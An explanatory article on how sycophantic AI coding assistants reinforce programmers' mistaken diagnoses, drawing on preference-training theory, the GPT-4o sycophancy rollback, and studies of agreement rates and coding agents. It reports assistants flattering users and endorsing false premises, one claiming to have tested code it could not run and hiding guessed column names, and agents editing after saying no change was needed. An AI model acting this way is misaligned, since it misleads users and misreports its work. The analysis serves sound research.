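# How agreeable, human-sounding AI assistants affect programmers' judgement

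## What an echo chamber between a programmer and an AI assistant would be

Many programmers now diagnose software faults by talking to an AI assistant, a system built on a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text) that answers in fluent prose and writes code on request. These assistants often accept what the user tells them. A programmer who starts from a wrong idea may therefore get the same idea back, better worded and apparently confirmed, and stop looking for the real fault. People call this an echo chamber, a term from the study of political media.

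In an invented example, a programmer looks after the order-history page of an online shop. The page takes about six seconds to load because the code loops through the forty orders on it and calls a delivery company's service to find each parcel, which takes 0.15 seconds per call. The database query takes only 0.05 seconds, but the programmer is fairly sure that the database is to blame. She tells the assistant that the page is slow because of the database and asks for a fix. The assistant calls this a sharp diagnosis and adds an index, a lookup structure that lets the database find rows without reading a whole table. This cuts the query to 0.01 seconds, but the page still takes about six seconds to load.

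The index is good code. If she times the query, she will find that it runs five times as fast, and she will have good reason to be pleased. But to find the loop, she would have to time every part of the page.

### From a stated assumption to misplaced confidence

The worry combines several claims that are easier to judge separately. A programmer says she suspects the database, and the assistant agrees. She trusts the assistant, perhaps more than before, because it seems to have understood her problem and writes like a capable colleague. Her belief about the database grows firmer, so she checks less, timing the query but not the page. She ends up confident of something false. The cycle then repeats from a worse starting point, because she no longer presents the database as a suspicion. She asks how to tune its cache now that the index is in, and the assistant bases its answer on a conversation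 that already includes its own agreement.

Any of these links can break. The assistant may ask whether she has measured anything. She may find the praise cloying and trust the assistant less. Or she may feel surer but still run the full timing, because her team expects a measurement with every performance fix.

Her error is a misconception, a wrong belief about how a program, library or system works, held with some confidence. The software company Karakun, writing on its developer blog, contrasts misconceptions with slips such as a forgotten condition or a call to the wrong method. It says assistants catch slips well, but misconceptions are harder to catch because they are part of the programmer's mental model, her picture of how the system behaves and what is wrong with it, and the assistant follows the framing she gives it. This is plausible, but Karakun offers it as opinion and reports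 no test.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to produce text that agrees with, validates or praises the user whether or not that is warranted. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for both excessive agreement and flattery. Either can occur without the other. A reply could add the index without complimenting the programmer, or compliment her clear description and then tell her that she is wrong. Preference training, which adjusts a model towards answers that human raters or users prefer, is probably part of the cause.

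One agreeable reply does not show sycophancy, however, because the same reply would have been correct if the database had been at fault. To show sycophancy, a researcher has to give the system the same problem with and without the user's opinion and see whether the answer changes. Marozzo and Liò (2026), in *LLM-as-an-Investigator*, did this with ten mechanical, electrical and hydraulic faults from technical forums (no software among them). Their diagnostic system, running on Gemini 3.8 Flash, separates what a user has observed, such as a pump that hums but does not start, from what the user conjectures, such as a faulty valve. It treats the conjecture as one more possible cause to investigate. Even so, when the researchers added a plausible but wrong conjecture to the problem description, the system settled on that cause in two of the ten cases, and its mean diagnostic score fell from 80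 to 76 out of 100. Ten selected cases are far too few to give a rate, but the distinction also applies to the shop page, where the programmer combined an observation ("it takes six seconds") and a conjecture ("because of the database") in one sentence.

The human contributes automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid and to discount, or not look for, contrary evidence. It leads people to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) and to miss problems that the aid did not flag (an error of omission). The programmer makes both errors at once, and the omission is worse because the loop stays in the code, while the index does little harm. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Alves and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which beginning programmers assumed that model-written code was correct even after a warning that it might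 contain bugs. The habit is older than language models. In a spreadsheet study that the paper also cites, people were far more likely to judge a wrong value correct than a correct value wrong, and merely seeing the spreadsheet produce values made them more confident in it.

Over-reliance means acting on AI output that is wrong or irrelevant. Unlike automation bias, it depends on the quality of the output, so a programmer who blindly follows correct advice shows automation bias but not over-reliance.

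Calibration is the match between how sure people are and how often they are right. A well-calibrated programmer who says "80% sure" about a hundred bugs is right about roughly eighty of them. Overconfidence, in its simplest numerical form, is a subtraction:

overconfidence = mean stated confidence − share of correct answers

If a programmer answers ten questions about her code, reports being 80% sure on average and gets six right, she is overconfident by 80 − 60 = 20 percentage points. A score of zero doesn't mean her confidence is reliable, though. Suppose she is 100% sure of five answers and 20% sure of the other five, and gets three right in each group. Her mean confidence and her share of correct answers are both 60%, so the formula gives zero, even though her confidence doesn't help her tell which answers are right.

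A helpful tool can also increase overconfidence, the gap between how sure a programmer is and how often she is right. If an assistant raises her accuracy from 60% to 70% and her confidence from 65% to 85%, her work improves but her overconfidence triples, from 5 percentage points to 15. The shop page alone can't show overconfidence in this sense, because someone who is rightly 80% sure is still wrong one time in five.

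### Echo chamber or epistemic bubble

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, complains that people use "echo chamber" for two different things. In an epistemic bubble, relevant voices are missing, often by accident, as when someone gets the news from friends who happen to think alike. An echo chamber is a community whose members trust one another a great deal and outsiders very little, and whose shared beliefs include reasons for distrusting outsiders. Exposure to the missing evidence can pop a bubble, but it may strengthen an echo chamber, because the members expected outsiders to say such things.

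By this standard, the programmer's situation is mostly a bubble. The assistant never mentioned the loop, but there is no community involved, and nobody has told her to distrust her colleagues or her profiler (a tool that measures where a program spends its time). One proper timing, or one colleague asking about the delivery service, would probably correct her view in minutes. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) describes a more general form of this omission, in which a chatbot commonly gives one response where a search engine gives a list, so users have trouble finding the views that the response left out. The term "echo chamber" is also commonly used more loosely. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026), an experiment on a live-events platform, applies it to chat that shows people a narrow slice of the catalogue, close to what they already had in mind, which Nguyen would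 call a bubble.

Bubbles also inflate confidence, through what Nguyen calls bootstrapped corroboration. Another person's agreement is normally a good reason to be more confident, but only if that person adds something new. Nguyen borrows an example from Wittgenstein, in which someone reads the same headline in a stack of identical newspapers and has no more reason to believe it after the tenth copy than after the first. The programmer's case is odder, because the assistant is repeating her own view. Asking the assistant again may not help either. O'Brien and colleagues note that some programmers check the model's code only by asking the model to explain it, and the explanation may also be wrong.

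The assistant's agreement is some evidence that the database is at fault if the assistant would have named the database unprompted. It might have, since slow queries often cause slow pages and it was trained on a great deal of programming text. But the programmer cannot tell from the reply whether it would have done so or was only agreeing with her. She could have learned more by describing the symptom without mentioning her suspicion.

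One half of Nguyen's stricter definition, inflated trust in the voice inside the chamber, fits a programmer and an AI assistant fairly well. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* argues that the norms of dialogue lead users to treat a chatbot's output as if it came from a competent partner with intentions, even when they know it is automated. *Technological folie à deux* (2025), a paper on chatbots and mental illness, uses the phrase "single-person echo chamber" for a user who keeps meeting their own interpretations, amplified and seemingly validated from outside. The paper describes many aspects of its proposal as speculative, and a programmer with a slow page is in a very different situation from the users it discusses.

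The other half, the discrediting of outsiders, would be present if the programmer dismissed a colleague's objection because "the AI already confirmed it". It would also be present if the assistant had told her beforehand that profilers exaggerate the time spent on network calls, so that she distrusted the one measurement that could correct her. For one person and one assistant, "echo chamber" can therefore usefully mean a setting in which the assistant keeps repeating the person's own view as if confirming it, while independent views are missing or discounted.

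Programming does have an advantage over politics or taste. In *Cognitive islands and runaway echo chambers* (2020), Nguyen describes fields in which a non-expert cannot test who is an expert, either directly or through a neighbouring field. Programming is not such a field, because anyone can run code. But running code tests whether it works, not whether a diagnosis of why it fails is correct. *DistDebug-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents look for bugs in systems spread over many machines, finds that diagnosis often lacks an easy pass/fail check. In one of its cases, the bug report focused on how the servers reach a majority, which led the agent to a coherent but wrong diagnosis. The fault was elsewhere in the server code. The shop page is an easier case, since a timing would show whether the diagnosis is right.

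### Completion, chat and agents

"AI assistant" covers three kinds of tool, and findings about one do not automatically hold for the others.

Code completion proposes the next lines while the programmer types. Her assumption reaches the tool through the code she has already written, even though she never states her diagnosis in words and the tool never praises it. If she starts typing an index, completion will help her finish it. The laboratory studies of GitHub Copilot that O'Brien and colleagues cite are relevant because Copilot began as a completion tool. Participants accepted generated code without validating it, and first-time users over-relied on it more than experienced users did.

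In chat, the programmer says what she believes and the assistant replies in sentences, which leaves room for agreement, warmth and praise. Real chat logs do contain false premises. O'Brien and colleagues screened 11,429 conversations about Python from 2023 and 2024, all with GPT-3.5-Turbo or GPT-4. In 450 of them, the user seemed to credit the assistant with an ability it lacked, such as opening a web address. The assistant explicitly refused in only a minority of these. In the rest, it hedged or answered as though it had done what the user asked. These misconceptions are about the assistant, not the user's program, and one cannot tell from a log whether the user was only trying something out.

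A coding agent edits files, runs commands and carries out programming tasks over many steps, so its agreement can take the form of changed code. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues, 2026) tested the agents Codex and Claude Code on 60 small, already clean Java programs, using five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. A simulated user asked ten times for more refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) and never said what to change or why. Most of the improvement in code quality came in the first turn, but the agents left the code untouched in only 454 of 3,000 turns, about 15%. In the most extreme case, an agent rewrote 31 times the original amount of code before it first stopped. No human took part, and the researchers deliberately made the simulated user demanding. Obeying a repeated order also differs from endorsing a mistaken belief, so this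 is evidence of compliance and only indirectly of the shop-page problem.

Agents that build on a false premise come closer to an echo chamber. *Failure as a Process* (2026) sorts 1,184 failed runs of command-line agents by cause and describes runs in which the agent adopts a wrong assumption about the task or its environment, then reasons consistently from it. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), which draws on 20,574 real sessions, reports that the agent assigns the problem to the wrong cause in 11.56% of the misalignments. That category is defined without regard to who first suggested the wrong cause. Unlike completion and plain chat, an agent can also check an assumption by running the program. It could load the order page, time each part and find the loop before touching the database.

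Researchers have mostly tested the links separately, on different people and different tools. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, none involving code, Cheng and colleagues found that even a single exchange with a sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility in a conflict. Jiang and colleagues measured only the assistant's behaviour. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) tests several links in one experiment, with novices who debugged machine-learning models. Combining results from separate studies is risky. Even if agreement raises trust on average in one group, and trust lowers checking on average in another, it doesn't follow that agreement lowers checking among professional programmers, because the ones who come to trust the assistant more may be the ones who test everything anyway.

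## Why assistants go along with a programmer's assumptions

In the order-page example, the trouble starts when the assistant accepts the programmer's idea about the database. Assistants do this partly because developers train models on people's choices between answers, though developers don't intend this result. A long conversation can strengthen the tendency.

### How preference training can reward agreement

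Preference training starts with a language model already trained on a large amount of text and, usually, on example answers. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a rater picks the better one. Suppose the request is the programmer's message about her slow page. The first answer agrees with her diagnosis and adds an index. The second suggests timing the whole page before changing anything. A rater with only a minute and no access to the shop may well prefer the first answer because it looks finished.

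The developer collects many thousands of these choices and uses them to fit a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score, r. The difference between two scores should match how often raters choose one answer over the other:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being chosen. A lead of 0.2 gives the higher-scoring answer a 55% probability, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. So if 55 raters in 100 choose the agreeing answer, its score ends up 0.2 higher. The formula doesn't include their reasons. Some may have found the answer friendlier, and others may share the belief that slow pages come from slow databases.

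In the last step, the developer adjusts the assistant so that its answers score higher, while a penalty keeps it from drifting too far from where it began. Researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out mathematically when it makes a model agree more with false beliefs. In the ideal case, the last step reweights every answer by its score:

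new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × r)

Here β stands for how hard the developer optimises, and ∝ means "in proportion to", because the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 100%. Suppose that before this step the assistant endorses the wrong diagnosis in 20% of its replies, and that every agreeing reply scores 0.2 higher than every correcting one. The share of agreeing replies then rises to 23% with β at 1, 40% with β at 5 and 65% with β at 10, although the raters' split is 55 to 45 in all three cases.

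A developer can also use the reward model later, by having the assistant write several answers and sending only the one with the highest score. If agreeing answers always score even slightly higher than the others, the user gets an agreeing answer whenever the assistant has written at least one. With eight answers and a 20% chance of agreement in each, the user gets an agreeing answer 1 − 0.8⁸ = 83% of the time. In practice, the scores of agreeing and other answers overlap, so the effect would be smaller.

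Optimisation barely increases the share of agreeing answers if the model almost always corrected the mistake beforehand, because there are few agreeing answers to favour. Even when most raters prefer agreement, optimisation doesn't always increase it. Suppose the assistant has ten possible corrections, all equally likely, and raters prefer the agreeing answer to nine of them by 60 to 40, but choose the tenth correction over it 99 times in 100. The corrections then score about 0.1 higher on average than the agreeing answer, because a lopsided choice affects the scores much more than a close one.

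A developer can reward the assistant when its code passes unit tests, small programs that check whether code gives the right result. This reward doesn't depend on taste. Shapira and colleagues say that if it still favoured agreement with errors, the fault would lie in how the developer had specified it. But the reward covers only what the tests check. A test of the shop's query would pass with the new index in place, even though the page would still take six seconds to load.

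### How strong the raters' taste is

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), a classic study mostly by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, tested five assistants of the time from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. After a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user suggested a wrong answer but said they were really not sure, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

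The researchers then looked for a cause in 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's own preference data. They had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic, and fitted a statistical model to predict the rater's choice from those labels. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors, but no single feature shifted the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points, which is close to the invented 55-to-45 split above. Raters also favoured truthful answers. When the researchers optimised answers against the reward model behind Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

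*From Preference Data to Personalization*, a Meta study by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), casts more doubt on the idea that raters simply like agreement. The researchers graded how agreeable the answers in three preference datasets were and recorded whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In the Anthropic data, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on competing models, and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has raters from five countries. It was often largest where the user was right, and models should keep that kind of agreement.

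The datasets disagreed where the user was wrong. On mistaken moral and interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, while Community Alignment's raters leaned the other way by 2.3 points. So a lot depends on who rates, which examples they see and what the developer asks them to judge. In 1,404 requests for personal advice, *ELEPHANT* (2025) reports more emotional validation and more indirect language in the preferred answers, but no difference in how often they accepted the user's framing. In the order page example, the assistant's mistake is to accept the programmer's framing and start work on the database.

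Given these results, preference data remains a plausible cause, but a weaker one than people often suggest. A model could still learn to agree too often from good data. If most users in the data are right, raters will correctly reward agreement, and the model may then also agree with users who are wrong.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models trained on preference data favour agreement. They took factual questions to which a user had added a wrong belief. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring answer from increasingly large batches, the chosen answers became more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest. The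 questions came from trivia and general-knowledge tests, so the 30–40% figure is not an estimate for debugging, but the direction of these changes matches the mathematics.

The same researchers conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the request also rates the answers, because that person may share the mistake. The programmer who blamed the database, for example, would be especially likely to approve of the index.

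Replacing human raters with AI judges doesn't necessarily remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write marking guides for qualities such as supportiveness and social harmony. Although the prompt didn't mention sycophancy, the guide for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." They trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, on 20 such guides and on 20 that stressed the opposite quality. After 1,000 steps, the models wrongly agreed in 39.9% of cases under the first set and 36.9% under the second. The gap is small, and the researchers had picked qualities likely to produce one. With 20 qualities picked at random, the effect went in both directions.

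### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually direct account of this kind of training going wrong in a product. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

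The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying that the changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen without anyone deciding to reward flattery. Suppose the main reward scores agreeing with a mistake 0.3 lower than correcting it, and the thumbs reward scores agreeing 0.5 higher. If the main reward counts for 90% of the total and the thumbs reward for the rest, agreeing scores 0.22 lower overall. If the main reward counts for only 60%, agreeing scores 0.02 higher, and optimisation starts to favour it.

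According to the news article *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, OpenAI asked testers to look at the model's tone and style before release but gave them no explicit instructions about sycophancy. Some testers felt that the model was slightly "off", but the company launched it anyway because users liked it in A/B tests, which give two groups of users different versions and compare their reactions. OpenAI therefore relied on users' approval both to train the model, at least partly, and to decide whether the training had worked.

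OpenAI's account covers its own product and concerns general chat more than programming, but the timing problem easily carries over. The company blamed the sycophancy on giving too much weight to short-term feedback, and the programmer would probably press thumbs-up when her query ran five times as fast, before anyone noticed that the page was still slow. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first post on the incident, OpenAI promised to change its training and its system prompts (standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message) to steer the model away from sycophancy.

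### How often newer models agree wrongly

Models now differ widely in how often they agree when they shouldn't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages, each with one claim that invites agreement, about a fact, a moral question, the user's own character or work, or the nature of AI. With no other context, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, and Claude models were among the lowest. An AI grader judged the answers, and it matched human judgements about 92% of the time in checks on 398 examples.

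These figures come from researchers at a single developer, which makes two of the 14 models. The set includes Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none of the flagship models of autumn 2026. The researchers wrote the messages to draw out agreement, so a rate of 30% doesn't mean that a model misleads its users in 30% of ordinary chats. The figures also don't cover a wrong diagnosis of a software fault. Marozzo and Liò's small test with pumps and valves comes closest to that.

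On average, the 14 models agreed inappropriately 34.2% of the time when the message suggested that the user didn't want to hear disagreement, and 14.0% of the time when it suggested that they did. "It's the database, just fix it" may therefore be a riskier way to begin than "I suspect the database, but I haven't measured it."

### What a conversation adds

An assistant's reply depends on the conversation so far, including its own earlier agreement, and on how the user states a belief. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, mention earlier tests in which models agreed more often with a belief stated in the first person ("I think") than in the third. Models also agreed more when the user stated the belief in the original question than when the user raised it only after an answer. A programmer asking for help with a bug will often state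 her own theory in both of these riskier ways, in the first person and in the original question.

Most tests of sycophancy use a single message with no conversation history. To get real history, Jain and colleagues, from MIT and Penn State, asked 38 students at US colleges to bring their everyday questions to a chatbot for two weeks. The chatbot ran on GPT 4.1 Mini and kept each student's messages in one continuous conversation. The students sent an average of 90 messages each, on topics from cooking to command-line problems.

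The researchers then placed these conversations before ten new requests for advice and gave them to five models. The requests came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. In all ten cases, the forum's users had decided that the person asking had behaved badly. An answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the user had done something wrong. In another condition, the models received a stored profile instead of the conversation. The profile was a summary of the user that a model had written from the conversation.

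| Model | Sycophantic answers without history | Change with the real conversation | Change with a stored profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | no significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

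In three of the models, a profile of a few hundred words about the user had a larger effect than two weeks of actual conversation. One reason may be that the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, which the plain conversation lacked. The effect isn't inevitable, since the rate at which GPT 5.1 failed to mention any wrongdoing stayed steady, but that rate was already 41% without history.

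Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found an effect in this direction, using invented users. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by 7 points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, which suggests that the profile's content matters, not just its presence.

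In their tests, inappropriate agreement fell by about 1.5 points when a long run of unrelated questions about mathematics, science and coding came before the message. Jain and colleagues, by contrast, found that unrelated conversations raised it by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two studies used different models, messages and unrelated material, so it's hard to say which result would hold in a programming session. Neither tested the case that matters most here, in which the user has repeated a wrong diagnosis earlier in the conversation. A coding assistant that keeps notes between sessions could store the user's mistaken claim that "the database is the bottleneck" as a fact about the project, and the next session would then begin with that mistake.

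In the MIT EECS news article *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Jain warns that people who rely on a model to think for them for a long time may end up in an echo chamber they can't escape. This warning goes beyond his data, because the study measured what the models wrote about quarrels and politics and did not test whether the students' own beliefs became firmer.

### False assumptions about the tool

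Programmers also make assumptions about what the assistant can do. In O'Brien and colleagues' chat logs from 2023 and 2024, the service handled only text and could not access the web or run programs. Users still seemed to expect it to read online material in 221 conversations, do calculations in 85, run code in 84 and produce images or other non-text output in 62. The assistant explicitly corrected them, for example by saying "I cannot run the code", in about a quarter of the conversations about online material and just over a third of those about running code, according to a rough keyword count.

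Sometimes the assistant's reply made the user's assumption look correct. One user asked the assistant to test some code before submitting it, and the assistant claimed to have tested the code against another website. Another user gave it a link to a weather dataset and asked for a program to analyse the data. The assistant couldn't open the link, so it wrote code with made-up column names. When the program crashed, the assistant told the user to check that the dataset contained those columns, without mentioning that it had guessed the names.

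It's debatable whether this is sycophancy. A model that has to write a program for a file it can't see will guess the column names whatever the user believes, and the logs contain no second version of the same request for comparison. Many current assistants can browse and run code, so these assumptions are also less wrong than they were. Still, the logs are examples of how a false premise survives when the reply looks successful.

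They also contain a hint about which assumptions last longest. Using internet addresses as a stand-in for people, O'Brien and colleagues found that 18% of the users who expected web access did so again in another conversation. All 62 requests for images and other non-text output came from different users, so none was a repeat. The researchers suggest that users can easily see that a picture is missing, while a plausible summary gives them no sign that the assistant didn't read the page. They also mention that users who got no picture may have just left. If the first explanation is right, the programmer's mistake about the order page will be hard to notice, because the index visibly does something useful.

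### Ten requests for more refactoring

A coding agent can go along with a user by rewriting files. Jiang and colleagues had a simulated user repeatedly ask Codex and Claude Code to refactor code that was already clean, and used six signals to measure this behaviour. The results below are averages for the study's 50 small algorithm programs.

| Signal | What it measures | Lowest and highest model |
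|---|---|---|
| Churn before the first stop | Lines changed up to the first turn without an edit, as a multiple of the original code | 8.2 (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 31.0 (GPT-5.4) |
| Editing after the first stop | Lines changed in all later turns, as the same multiple | 0 (GPT-5.4) to 6.7 (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| Editing despite a refusal | Share of the turns with a claim that no change was needed in which the agent edited anyway | 4% (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini) to 36% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
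| Rollback | Classes or methods that the agent added and later removed | 1.5 (GPT-5.5) to 13.0 (GPT-5.4) |
| Reimplementation | Classes or methods that the agent deleted and later brought back | 0.02 (both Claude models) to 1.3 (GPT-5.4-mini) |
| Return to the same place | Share of edits in parts that the agent had already changed | 4% (Claude Opus 4.8) to about 25% (the GPT models) |

The figure of 31 times the original code needs some care because it covers a whole ten-turn session, at about three times the file per turn. It comes from GPT-5.4, which never stopped before the last turn on these programs. The files had between 13 and 229 lines, and rewriting a 20-line file takes little work. On ten larger student programs, the churn before the first stop was only 0.47 to 0.88 times the original code.

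How early a model stopped editing was also a poor guide to how much it changed overall. Claude Opus 4.8 first declined to edit after about three turns on average, sooner than any other model, but resumed editing when the user asked again. Its edits before and after that first refusal totalled about 16 times the original code. The total was about 10 times for both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, which first declined later.

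On the student programs, Opus made edits in 72% of the turns in which it claimed that no change was needed. Some of these turns are probably contradictory. But the researchers found the claims by searching for key phrases, so the count could also include turns in which Opus made an edit and then reported that nothing more was needed.

When Jiang and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 more room to reason, it still kept editing. Agents also kept editing on large open-source projects, where a single turn could change thousands of lines. They rewrote even more for a simulated expert who gave concrete directions than for the vague novice, although following an expert's concrete directions is much harder to call a fault. The researchers did not check whether the programs still worked after the edits, so the study shows needless change and extra work for reviewers, but not how many bugs the edits introduced.

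### Obeying an instruction and endorsing a belief

The refactoring study rests on a judgement that a good agent should decline further edits once the code is clean. Many programmers would disagree and say that a tool should do as it is told. The user may have reasons she hasn't mentioned, such as a house style or a planned change. An agent that turned down ordinary requests because it rated the code good enough would be tiresome to work with, and its rating might be wrong. This objection is fair when applied to the agent's actions. The simulated user asked for edits ten times and mostly got them.

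But the objection doesn't extend to what the assistant tells the programmer about her program. An assistant can follow her instruction to add an index whatever is slowing the page, but her authority over the code doesn't make her right that the database is the cause. If the assistant adds the index and reports that the query takes only 0.05 seconds of the page's six, it has done what she asked without endorsing her diagnosis. A reply could also praise her diagnosis but leave her to write the index herself.

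Requests often combine a goal with a theory about the problem. The programmer asked for a faster page and said the database was making it slow, so even a strictly obedient assistant has to decide whether to serve her goal or her theory. Asking her is often the easiest solution. In the refactoring study, the agents asked the user for a concrete goal in 275 of the 454 turns in which they left the code unchanged.

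An agent's edit can also be taken later as agreement with the programmer's diagnosis. If a programmer wrongly blames a slow order page on a missing database index, and the agent records its change as "Fix slow order page by indexing the database", the next person to read the project's history will see that the index solved the problem. When a user names the wrong cause of a bug, a test of coding agents would therefore need to score whether the agent makes the edit separately from whether it repeats the cause as fact.

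## How agreement makes a belief firmer without making it truer

The programmer with the slow order page suspects the database, and the assistant has just agreed with her. This is evidence for her diagnosis only if the assistant agrees more often with right diagnoses than with wrong ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the size of the change:

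new odds = old odds × (chance of agreement if she is right ÷ chance of agreement if she is wrong)

Suppose she starts 60% sure that the database is at fault, and in 100 cases like hers it is at fault in 60. A discerning assistant agrees with 80% of right diagnoses and 20% of wrong ones. It agrees in 48 of the 60 cases and in 8 of the other 40, so 48 of its 56 agreements are correct, and she should now be 86% sure. An agreeable assistant agrees with 95% of right diagnoses and 85% of wrong ones. It agrees in 57 of the 60 cases and in 34 of the other 40, so only 57 of its 91 agreements are correct, and she should be 63% sure.

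She can't tell from one reply which assistant she has. If she mistakes the agreeable one for the discerning one, her confidence rises to 86% after it agrees once and to 96% after it agrees again.

| What the assistant does | How sure she should be with the discerning assistant | How sure she should be with the agreeable assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees once | 86% | 63% |
| Agrees twice, independently | 96% | 65% |
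| Disagrees once | 27% | 33% |

The agreeable assistant's rare objections are almost as informative as the discerning one's, but its agreement, which she will nearly always get, is very weak evidence. If she mistakes it for the discerning assistant in all 100 cases, then in 91 of them she ends up 86% sure that the database is at fault, and in the other 9 she ends up 27% sure. Her confidence averages about 80%, but the database is at fault in only 60 cases, so she is overconfident by 20 percentage points. If she knew how freely the assistant agrees, her average would stay at 60%.

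### Why a second agreement adds so little

The 96% also depends on the two agreements being independent. Whatever the real cause is, the assistant's first reply must not affect whether it agrees again. In a conversation, the second reply usually depends partly on the first. If even the discerning assistant always repeated itself, the programmer should stay at 86% however often she asked. If it repeated itself half the time and judged afresh the other half, a second agreement would justify 90%.

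Opening a new chat removes the earlier reply, but the model has the same training and is prone to the same mistakes. If the programmer states her suspicion again, she reintroduces whatever made the assistant agree the first time.

An assistant can have good reason to take her word, since she knows the shop and it may have seen only a few lines of code. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that sycophancy and useful updating on what a user says draw on partly overlapping components inside a model, so reducing one risks reducing the other. But even when the assistant is right to trust her, its agreement is based on her knowledge of the shop, which she had already taken into account when she was 60% sure.

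### Evidence chosen to fit a belief

Assistants rarely just say yes. They add reasons and examples, and these can mislead even if every one is true. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, treat sycophancy as a biased way of choosing examples. In their mathematical model, a user has some initial evidence, d₀, and tells a chatbot her current hypothesis, h*. The chatbot replies with a new piece of evidence, d₁, and she applies Bayes' rule to every hypothesis h that she is considering:

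p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀)

An unbiased chatbot ignores the user's hypothesis, h*, and draws the evidence it shows her, d₁, from the process that actually generates such evidence. Over many rounds, her belief moves towards the truth. A sycophantic chatbot draws d₁ from what one would expect to see if h* were true. She doesn't know this, so she updates her belief in the same way. Her reasoning is then circular because she is testing h* with evidence that the chatbot produced by assuming h*.

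Batista and Griffiths prove that, averaged over all the hypotheses a programmer might have named and all the replies she might have received, her new belief equals her old one. The chatbot's examples turn up as often as she already expected, so on average she learns nothing from them. Individual users' beliefs still change a great deal. If 100 programmers each see a 60% chance that the database is the cause and a 40% chance that the delivery calls are, and they name suspects in those proportions, sixty will blame the database and forty the calls. After enough evidence that fits their suspect, all of them will be nearly certain they named the right one, but the group as a whole will be no closer to the cause than before.

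This can happen without wishful thinking, but only if the user takes the examples for a fair sample. If she knew that the chatbot would find fitting examples whatever the truth was, she would stay at 60%. The effect also requires the chatbot to draw all its evidence from her hypothesis. Once some of it comes from the real world, she will meet facts that her hypothesis makes unlikely, and if the hypothesis is a strict rule, one counterexample refutes it.

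Even the unbiased chatbot leads her to the truth only if it is among the hypotheses she is considering. Otherwise, she settles on whichever of them fits the evidence best. A programmer who has never thought of the delivery service could blame the wrong part of the shop even when the evidence is fair.

### The rule-discovery experiment

Batista and Griffiths tested their prediction with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Wason published in 1960. In the original, people learned that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule and had to find the rule by trying other triples. Most tried triples that fitted their own guess. Someone who suspected "increasing even numbers" would try 8-10-12 and learn that it fitted. But the rule was "increasing numbers", which 8-10-12 also fits, so this accurate feedback could not reveal that their guess was too narrow.

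In the new version, the rule was that all three numbers must be even, and a chatbot running on GPT-5.1-Chat supplied the triples. The researchers recruited 557 people online. Everyone started with 2-4-6, stated a rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. They then did the same after each of two more triples. The researchers gave the chatbot one of five instructions:

| What the chatbot had to do | Participants who found the rule |
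|---|---|
| Show random even numbers, whatever the guess | 29.5% |
| Show triples that broke the guess | 14.1% |
| Validate the participant enthusiastically, with no instruction about triples | 11.8% |
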